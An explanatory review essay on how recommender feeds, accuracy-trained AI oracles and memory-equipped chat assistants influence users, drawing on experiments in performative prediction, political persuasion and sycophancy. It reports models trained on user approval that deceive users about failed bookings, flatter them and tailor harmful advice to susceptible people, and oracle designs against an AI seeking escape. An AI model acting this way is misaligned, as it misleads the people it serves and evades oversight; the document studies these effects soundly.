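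The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, run by Stray and colleagues, tested whether anything like it could last. The researchers gave 9,386 people a browser extension that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers for up to six months around the 2024 election. One group kept the default rankings, and participants didn't know which version they had. The other five groups each got a different rule:

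- Two rules only reordered posts. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion. The other did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- Two replaced political posts, either with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value or with ones that contradicted party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- One inserted news stories from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, matched to the user's interests.

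The five rules produced the small average fall in affective polarization described earlier (about 0.03 standard deviations), but they didn't change most of the ten outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, including well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for political violence. Reports of positive experiences on the platforms fell slightly. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes more per day on X, so ranking posts for something other than engagement doesn't always reduce engagement.

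The rule that moved insults down and the rule that added news also each had a significant effect on polarization when tested separately. The first changed only the order and the second changed the pool, so either kind of change seems able to produce an effect. The other three rules may have had effects that went undetected, because each group was fairly small and the expected effects were tiny.

The extension could only work with the thirty to fifty posts that each platform had already selected, plus whatever it added, so most of the pool still came from engagement ranking, even for people whose feeds were supposed to be ranked for something else. It also couldn't change feeds on phones or what other people posted. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a rule for everyone, since writers would then have a reason to produce different posts. That is a reasonable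 guess, but the experiment didn't test it.

### What each explanation can claim

| Experiment | Scoring rule | Pool of posts | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | From recency to X's ranking | Adds accounts not followed | 0.12 SD more conservative; polarization unmoved |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | From X's ranking to recency | Drops accounts not followed | None detected |
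| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | From default to recency | Same friends, Pages and groups | None detected |
| Milli and colleagues, stated preferences | From engagement to what users say they want | Same twenty or so tweets | No significant difference in feelings about either side |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Moves hostile posts | Same | Polarization down about 2.1 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rules | Changed by three of the five | Polarization down about 0.03 SD, or 1.5 degrees |

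The null results would seem to count heavily against the idea that feeds reshape people, but they come from people who had used the ranked feed for a long time. Suppose that years of such a feed have moved someone's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, and that the change fades by 10% a month once the feed is gone. An experiment that switches the feed off and measures people three months later would find a difference of

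0.12 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 0.03

or about a quarter of the real effect. After seven weeks, the difference would be about 0.02. The switch-off comparison on X had a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, judging by its reported significance level, so it couldn't have distinguished 0.02 from nothing. If the change didn't fade at all, the measured difference would be zero however long the experiment ran. These numbers are invented, apart from the 0.12, but the problem is general. A null result is nearly as likely if the feed changed people for good as if it never changed them, so it does little to tell the two apart.

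The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments are more useful as evidence about remedies. They indicate that switching off engagement ranking would not quickly have made existing users less polarized, at least on those platforms at that time. Long exposure doesn't make people impossible to change, though, because the people in Piccardi's and Stray's experiments were already using the platforms and still changed a little.

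Supporters of the target explanation can cite those two experiments as evidence that the scoring rule matters. Piccardi and colleagues changed the rule without changing the pool, and people's feelings changed. But the new rule targeted hostile posts, so the result shows that a rule designed to reduce hostility can do so, without showing that engagement ranking creates hostility. The X experiment comes closest to showing that, but the pool changed too.

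The strongest evidence for the channel explanation is what happened to follows on X. A chronological feed has no engagement target, but it would still show posts from accounts that people had found through the algorithm. Experiments that remove the whole channel also fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018, and so lost both the ranking and the accounts they followed, became less polarized. The Facebook experiments that altered the selection a good deal and changed no attitudes are evidence against the explanation. A defender can reply that a difference of a few posts in every hundred is small, but would then be conceding that the channel has limited power over settled political views.

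Of the three views, the combined one fits the X results best. Ranking by engagement influenced which accounts people came across, and people who followed those accounts kept seeing them afterwards. This is also the clearest case in these experiments of a recommender changing its users, since the algorithm changed people's follow lists, which persist.

The experiments measured how changing the ranking rule affected users, but none tested whether the ranking was aimed at changing them. Testing that would require varying how much the platform gains from changes in its users and measuring whether the ranking shifts in response. X's algorithm might have recommended the same activists even if following them had made people use X less.

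A better experiment for separating the effect of what a recommender optimizes from the effect of its choosing what people see would start with new users, because no earlier algorithm could have influenced whom they follow. It would give everyone the same pool of posts, assign them at random to different scoring rules, and run for a year or more. Only a platform could easily do this. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) described a collaboration with Meta that partly matched this design. Facebook's ranking would respond to volunteers' own feedback over several months, but these volunteers, too, already had Facebook accounts.

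## What each answer implies for AI systems trained only to be accurate

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Engineers could reward one for accuracy alone, not for clicks or return visits. If recommender systems change their users because of what they optimize, such an oracle should be much safer than a feed. If they change users by choosing what people see, the oracle will still influence people, because they read its answers and act on them.

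But accuracy is an optimization target too, and a system can sometimes become more accurate by changing what it makes predictions about.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction is one that changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and also lists recommendations, since they shape preferences and therefore what people consume.

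A performative forecast, one that affects the outcomes it predicts, can be good in two ways. It is *stable* if no other forecast would have a lower error on the outcomes that follow from announcing it, so retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. It is *optimal* if no other forecast, had it been announced instead, would have had a lower error on the outcomes that followed.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads if the forecaster announces 50%, and each point added to the forecast raises the chance by 0.3 points. If the forecaster announces p and the chance of heads is then q, the expected squared error is

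(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability. The second is the error that remains even when the probability is right, because nobody can know how the coin will land.

A forecast of 64.3% is stable, because announcing it makes the chance of heads 64.3%. Its error is 0.230, all from the second term, which measures the coin's unpredictability. A forecast of 75% has the lowest error, even though announcing it raises the chance of heads to only 67.5%. The exaggeration adds 0.006 to the first term, the squared gap between the forecast and the chance of heads, but subtracts 0.010 from the second by making the coin more predictable. Russell's click-maximizing algorithm benefits in the same way from making its users more predictable.

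In this example, the gain is small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal forecasts are close together if the world responds only mildly to the forecast and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Under similar conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable forecast. Outside those conditions, retraining may never settle, or it may settle on a bad forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable forecasts end up at the one with the highest possible error.

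### A forecast of a bank run

A bank run is a case where the response to a forecast can be strong. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money. If it announces 5%, they stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it announces 99%, they panic and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the announced probability matches the real one, so the first term of the error is zero for each. The second term is

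0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

for the calm forecast and

0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

for the alarming one. A system that picks whichever announcement leads to the lower error will therefore announce 99% and cause the run.

The bank's failure does not in itself improve the system's accuracy score. If even the most alarming forecast could raise the chance of a run only to 80%, a calibrated forecast of 80% would have an error of 0.16, and the system would announce 5% instead. Its influence is therefore directed toward the more predictable outcome, although it is trained only to be accurate. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of effect auto-induced distributional shift.

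Checking the system's record wouldn't expose the problem, because the run would happen as forecast. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that a history of accuracy seems to count in a predictor's favor even when nobody knows why it succeeds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the truth, meaning roughly that no practical test could tell the two apart.

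Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a more gradual version of the bank run. If the newspaper's system announces p, the chance of a run becomes

q = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are calibrated. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a calibrated forecast lying between others, like 60% here, never scores best. They consider this preference for extremes undesirable because it gives even an honest forecaster a reason to favor one outcome over another.

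Here, though, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error isn't calibrated. If the system announces a 100% chance of a run, the actual chance becomes 94.6%, and the expected squared error is only 0.054. So a system that minimizes squared error would make a run likely and also overstate its probability.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to be safe however intelligent the oracle is. The paper assumes that the oracle wants to escape its operators' control and that at least one possible answer would persuade them to release it. It mentions news aggregators as existing, very weak manipulative oracles, because they deliver news that reinforces what readers think.

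Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. The operators ask about something that a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months. Occasionally, at random, the machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

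R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true value F. Since only hidden answers count, the oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees its forecast. It can't gain by frightening depositors, because in the cases that affect its reward they never hear from it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When people did see it, the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a published forecast of 6 made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict the profits companies made when nobody saw the forecast.

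Whether that matters depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to buy shares after a forecast comes out needs to know what will happen now that it is public. Someone asking about dangers may prefer the counterfactual answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that predictions of future risks should become self-negating prophecies, since a warning is meant to prevent what it describes. A counterfactual oracle loses no reward if it warns of a flood that people then avert. The paper also proposes a version in which answers go unread only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to hide the real ones.

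Other difficulties are practical. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, it takes a hundred thousand questions to produce a thousand training examples. If the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment works, its answer will be useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, or the first may predict what happens once people have read the second's answer.

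The design removes the reward for influencing people, but the oracle's forecasts still influence them. If a 20% forecast is enough to frighten depositors, an honest forecast of 20% will start a bank run. The oracle's influence is now incidental by the definitions used for feeds.

### Limiting what an oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. At the extreme, it can answer only yes or no. The operators could also estimate the length of the shortest message that might persuade someone to release the oracle, and allow only shorter messages. The oracle's reward must depend on the current answer alone, or it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Answers from two oracles can also be dangerous in combination. If a five-bit message is safe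 and the operators get five bits from each oracle, they have received a ten-bit message that nobody has checked for safety.

People read this oracle's answers before the outcome is known, so self-fulfilling forecasts are still possible. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer doesn't change when the oracle gives it. They say the worst questions are those in which the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it. "Will there be a run on this bank?" is such a question, because a one-word answer can start the run. Limiting the length of answers protects against elaborate manipulation, but even a very short answer can influence people who trust the oracle.

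### Changing how forecasts are scored

Another approach is to let people read every answer but train the system with a scoring rule that rewards honesty. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by reporting its true beliefs. One proper rule is based on squared error, and another is the logarithmic rule, which developers use in training large language models.

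Oesterheld and colleagues show that when forecasts affect outcomes, every strictly proper scoring rule gives its best score to a dishonest forecast in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions, an honest forecast almost never scores best unless it gives one outcome a probability of 100%. They simulated 948 random environments with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities, which is about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

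With only two outcomes, some proper scoring rules can keep the error as small as desired, provided that the forecast's influence is bounded. But the reward for accuracy under these rules varies enormously. A forecaster might earn millions for accuracy when the true probability is near two thirds and only cents when it is near one half, so a system trained this way could be much worse at some forecasts than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the error arbitrarily small. Where several honest forecasts exist, even a successful rule leaves the forecaster with a preference for one of the extremes.

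One proposal is to change the training procedure. A forecaster could improve its forecast while treating the probability of the outcome as fixed, then observe the new probability and repeat. It would correct its errors without comparing the outcomes that different forecasts would cause. When this process settles, the forecast is honest. In a bank example, a forecaster that keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting probability moves towards 10% if it starts below 60%, and towards 90% if it starts above 60%.

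A forecaster of bank runs that is trained only to be accurate is like a myopic recommender. It can settle on a forecast that makes a run likely if its starting forecast is too high, even though it doesn't steer depositors towards panic. That forecast is then accurate, so further training doesn't change it. With the same target and the same public, a run can end up likely or unlikely depending on the starting forecast.

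Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 online story about a prediction machine, connects this problem with inner optimizers, parts of a trained system that pursue goals of their own. A predictor that contained one might compare the consequences of different forecasts, even though the training method never did. A predictor without one could also drift into self-fulfilling forecasts, because training corrects only the forecasts that fail. A capable predictor might anticipate that drift and make a self-fulfilling forecast right away.

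*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that keeping a predictor from knowing about itself won't prevent self-fulfilling prophecies if it knows of anything whose predictions always seem to come true. The predictor can forecast what happens after that source makes a prediction, revise its forecast accordingly, and repeat until the forecast is consistent with what it expects to follow. It then has a self-fulfilling prophecy, even though it doesn't know that it is the source.

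*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" intended to have no goals in the world. Its training objective wouldn't depend on its interactions with the world, and operators might restrict it to counterfactual questions. The stated purpose is to reduce the risk that it becomes an agent or influences the world in subtler ways. The paper also proposes using it to help researchers build more capable AI systems safely.

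A fixed training objective would remove the most direct reward for steering people, because nothing that happened after an answer would affect its score. But if developers released several versions and kept whichever had the best forecasting record, they would favor versions whose forecasts came true, even when the forecasts came true because people had read them. Population-based training had this effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Counterfactual questions would help, but people would still read the answers, as they do with Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle.

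### Choosing among true answers

Many questions don't ask for a forecast and can't be answered with a single number. Suppose a resident asks an oracle about a proposed bypass before a local vote. Six facts are relevant, three in favor and three against, but the answer has room for only three. The oracle can therefore give 20 different answers, all completely true. One gives only the case for the bypass, one gives only the case against, and the other 18 are mixed.

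A score that penalizes only false statements can't distinguish these answers, so something else will determine which one the system gives, such as which facts were most common in the training data or which answers human raters preferred. Scoring for completeness would help, but someone would have to decide which facts mattered. The order of the facts could also matter, as it did for Reddit posts. The question also narrows the choice, because an oracle that answers exactly what it is asked will give the three facts in favor to someone who asks about the benefits.

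*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested this kind of selection with about 2,000 people. Each person saw a mock search page on one of four publicly debated issues. Some saw an AI summary that emphasized benefits, some saw one that emphasized harms, and a control group saw the same search results without a summary. The summaries significantly affected people's attitudes, what they intended to do and which policies they supported, and they were persuasive even halfway down the page. The influence was stronger among people who knew less about the topic or trusted AI more. The researchers chose what the summaries emphasized, so the experiment doesn't show whether a deployed search engine's summaries would emphasize benefits or harms.

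Language models can favor one politician over another without being asked to. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models refused questions about negative effects 35.6% of the time for Biden and 16.9% for Trump, and questions about positive effects 15.8% of the time for Biden and 21.0% for Trump. They also wrote more about the benefits of Biden's policies than Trump's (170 words versus 147) and more about the harms of Trump's than Biden's (165 versus 144). A refusal makes no false statement, and a longer answer can be entirely accurate, so a check for accuracy alone could miss these differences.

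The researchers then had 695 registered American voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. They didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone. Another 240 voters wrote down their own thoughts instead. Before and after, participants split 100% between the two candidates to show how they leaned. Compared with the writing group, those who talked to a model moved towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

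Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead in their sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. That number is less informative because it compares the same people before and after and counts even a slight lean as a full vote, so someone who moved from 50% to 51% was counted as a new Biden voter. Most of the movement came from people who began neutral, who went from 50% to 54.2% for Biden on average, and from Trump supporters, who went from 8.1% to 10.6%. Biden supporters stayed at 93.1%.

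This is some of the best evidence that answers can influence people even when persuasion isn't the target, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't show that the selection of facts caused this. Some participants thought the model had made good points, while others found it biased and moved further towards Trump. GPT-4 Turbo's answers leaned least towards Biden and had the largest effect, though the differences between the models were too small to mean much.

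Treating the effect of a chat as the effect of its content raises another difficulty. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of the assignment, but that what is then said depends partly on the people. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both assigned to an uncivil chatbot may have quite different conversations. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers could give people fixed answers containing different true facts, as the search experiment came close to doing.

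*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) compared 43 models with American voters and politicians and found that models which looked moderate overall often took strongly partisan positions, some left and some right, that canceled out. In a randomized experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved towards the position measured for that model by 3.5 percentage points on average. A model could therefore pass an overall test of political balance while pushing people one way on guns and the other way on taxes.

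Being influenced can be good, since people ask questions to learn, and learning may change their minds. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the effects of chatting with six language models with those of deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue in depth before giving their opinions. The chats lasted about ten minutes on average, and the changes in attitudes were significantly correlated with those from the polls, including within each political party. This suggests that the models moved people in roughly the same direction as discussion with other people does, though a correlation doesn't rule out a lean on particular issues.

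### Telling a model to persuade

Experiments that explicitly instructed models to persuade found larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A prompt to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

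Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment can't show how much of the 8.3 points came from the instruction, because it had no group that discussed the same issues with a model told only to inform. Subtracting Potter and colleagues' effect of about 2 points doesn't solve this, because the two experiments differed in other ways. Potter and colleagues measured support for two very famous candidates, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with statements about policy, where people's views are usually easier to change. The countries and most of the models were also different.

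It does show what happens when a chatbot's replies are chosen for persuasiveness. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies at every turn and use the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 points on average. The effect of a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Personalizing the arguments added 0.4 points, so most of the persuasion didn't depend on knowing much about the listener.

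The number of factual claims predicted a model's persuasiveness much better. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. But only 62% of its claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts.

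Most of the evidence suggests that training for accuracy does not limit persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones helped. Training the open-source models to copy earlier successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, and a model with enough true ones could probably persuade people just as well. A strict accuracy requirement might still indirectly make a model less persuasive if it ran out of true things to say.

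Models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations each. AI changed attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than they did. In a separate experiment with real money, people gave an average of about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to AI than after talking to canvassers, so the effects aren't limited to what people say in surveys. All the conversations were in writing, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces, which are presumably a large part of their usual advantage.

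Trust also affects these results. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe, 2026), 2,144 people discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%. This is a mixed result for using labels to protect people, because the model was correcting mistakes and the warning made the correction less effective.

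These experiments also put people in an unusual situation, since few would otherwise spend nine minutes debating a policy with a chatbot. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined what people ask about politics and government. Looking for information, writing, and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages, and much of this was practical, such as dealing with public institutions. We can learn little from a persuasion experiment about someone who needs help with a benefits form. But many of these people were asking for information, and an accurate model still has to select which facts to give them.

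## What each answer implies for chat assistants with memory

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT combines the two suspected causes more closely than a feed does. Developers train it partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly, and they judge new versions partly by how people use them. The assistant also chooses what a person sees, and it usually gives one answer rather than a list like a feed's, so the user has nothing to compare it with. An assistant with memory can also tailor that answer using information about the user from earlier conversations.

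If recommender systems change their users through what they optimize, then memory in a chat assistant matters mainly because it helps an assistant trained for approval work out what each person wants to hear. If they change users by choosing what people see, memory would matter even in an assistant not trained for approval, because it changes which facts and advice each user gets.

### What an assistant remembers

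In the simplest design, the software saves short notes about the user and gives them to the model along with the next question. The model itself doesn't change. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people. They were among 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated their chat histories.

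ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without being asked, and only 4% followed a message in which the user asked it to remember, save or forget something. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. But in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same share of unrequested notes (over 95%) in a larger group in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a search that covered several languages and allowed for typing errors.

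About half of the notes in Dash and colleagues' sample recorded something psychological, most often a preference or a goal. One note recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Health information appeared in the notes of 35% of participants, even though OpenAI's policy was not to save it unless the user asked.

A language model judge rated 77% of ChatGPT's notes as stated in or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as logical inferences, and the rest as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana.

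Accurate notes can still give a distorted picture, because someone or something has to choose what to keep. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to record temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. A person who complains of sleeping badly during a stressful week could end up with a note about insomnia that the assistant still uses months later.

Both audits used data from before June 2026, when OpenAI began to replace this system with one it calls dreaming. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes it as a way to keep memory correct and up to date over several years of use. In a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), the company says that a background process learns from many conversations without relying on explicit requests to remember something. So users probably have even less say in what ChatGPT remembers than they did when the researchers collected the data.

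Memory also creates a feedback loop like the one in a feed, but it continues without retraining the model. Suppose an assistant suggests to a tired user that he has burnout. He starts to describe himself that way, and the assistant saves a note and later answers his questions about work as it would for someone with burnout. Those answers give him more reason to think he has it.

### Models trained on their users' ratings

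Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chat model learns when its reward is the user's approval. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

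The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior in certain situations. Some wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to give it. Others asked the model to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. They couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior.

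Not every user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice.

A model can gain approval by giving different users different advice. As a simplified example, suppose that 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, one that encourages everyone gets 2%, and one that can tell the two groups apart gets 100%. The gain over giving everyone sound advice is only two percentage points, but it requires information about the user, which memory provides. A note that someone relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice resembles the cues in this experiment, where the descriptions of susceptible users implied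 that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Neither study provides evidence that ChatGPT uses such notes in this way.

The therapy experiment shows that training can produce replies aimed at approval, since the model gave harmful advice only where doing so increased its reward. It doesn't show that the model aimed to change anyone. Each conversation ended with the rating, so whatever the user did afterwards had no effect on the reward. By the test for aimed influence described earlier, any lasting harm to the user would be incidental.

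Another experiment does involve aimed influence on users. The users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The reward depended on what the advice led the user to do, as in Russell's argument about feeds, although the horizon was only two turns. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behavior.

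None of these experiments used real users. They are good evidence that a common type of training can produce a model that finds and exploits people who reward bad advice, but little evidence of how many such people there are.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

Real users' ratings contributed to a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI said it also fueled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

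According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

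User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI's usual evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, a decision it later called wrong. A feed company makes the same kind of choice when it keeps the weights that do best in a randomized test.

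OpenAI's account is better evidence for the target explanation than outsiders have for most feeds, because the company built the system and identified a reward signal as part of the cause. But OpenAI made that judgment within days of the event, and its published account doesn't include a test that removes one change at a time. The account also somewhat supports the channel explanation, since OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases", though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

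In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the update, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests measuring success over a longer period, for example by whether people come back. But that would help only if flattery made people less likely to return.

### Why people prefer agreeable advice

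Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint of research later published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

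They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The written replies had larger effects, about 2 points and 1.5 points respectively.

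These differences are between two kinds of chatbot, so they don't measure how far each one moved people from what they would have thought without advice. The critical chatbot may have talked some participants out of a view that the sycophantic one would have left unchanged. The researchers measured judgments and intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether anyone failed to apologize as a result.

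Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with return visits, a longer-term measure, would therefore still have a reason to make its assistant sycophantic.

This is also why sycophancy can spread without any system planning to change its users. People who already feel sure they are right will approve of a reply that agrees with them, even if it doesn't make them any surer. The greater certainty that Cheng and colleagues observed could be a side effect of training assistants to give replies that people like immediately. This is the same point as the "clicks now" objection to Russell's account of feeds.

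In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, so it may have influenced participants partly through what it left out. The reward explains why such replies would become common.

### Giving an unchanged model a memory

If training were the whole explanation, giving a trained model information about its user should make little difference to how often it agrees with them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with 38 American students in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. The students used a chatbot for their usual questions for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models as context and asked each for advice on ten conflicts adapted from the same Reddit forum. In one, a guest takes both vegan and non-vegan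 dishes to a vegan friend's dinner and asks whether that was wrong.

An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened when the models had no information about the student, and how many percentage points the rate rose when they had the student's full conversations or a short memory profile based on them.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
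|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini sided completely with the user in about three answers out of ten without memory and more than seven out of ten with it, though the model received no further training. The rates without memory are less informative than the increase, because the researchers shortened the Reddit posts and removed many details. Some of the behavior left in the posts seems harmless, such as wanting a quiet home after work, and telling that person they did nothing wrong isn't necessarily flattery. But the conflicts were the same with and without memory, so this doesn't explain the increase.

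A profile of at most 20 sentences had a much larger effect on three of the models than the full conversations it summarized, probably because it came with an instruction to use the person's personality traits in the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalize may influence agreement more than information about the user does. They didn't test the instruction with an empty profile, or the profile without the instruction, so the 45 points are the combined effect of both.

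Other results suggest that details about the user mattered less than one might expect. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it agreed. Some models became more agreeable when the researchers gave them conversations that contained nothing about the user, with increases of 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama figure deserves some caution because the researchers had to exclude the 55% of these conversations that led the model to produce nonsense.

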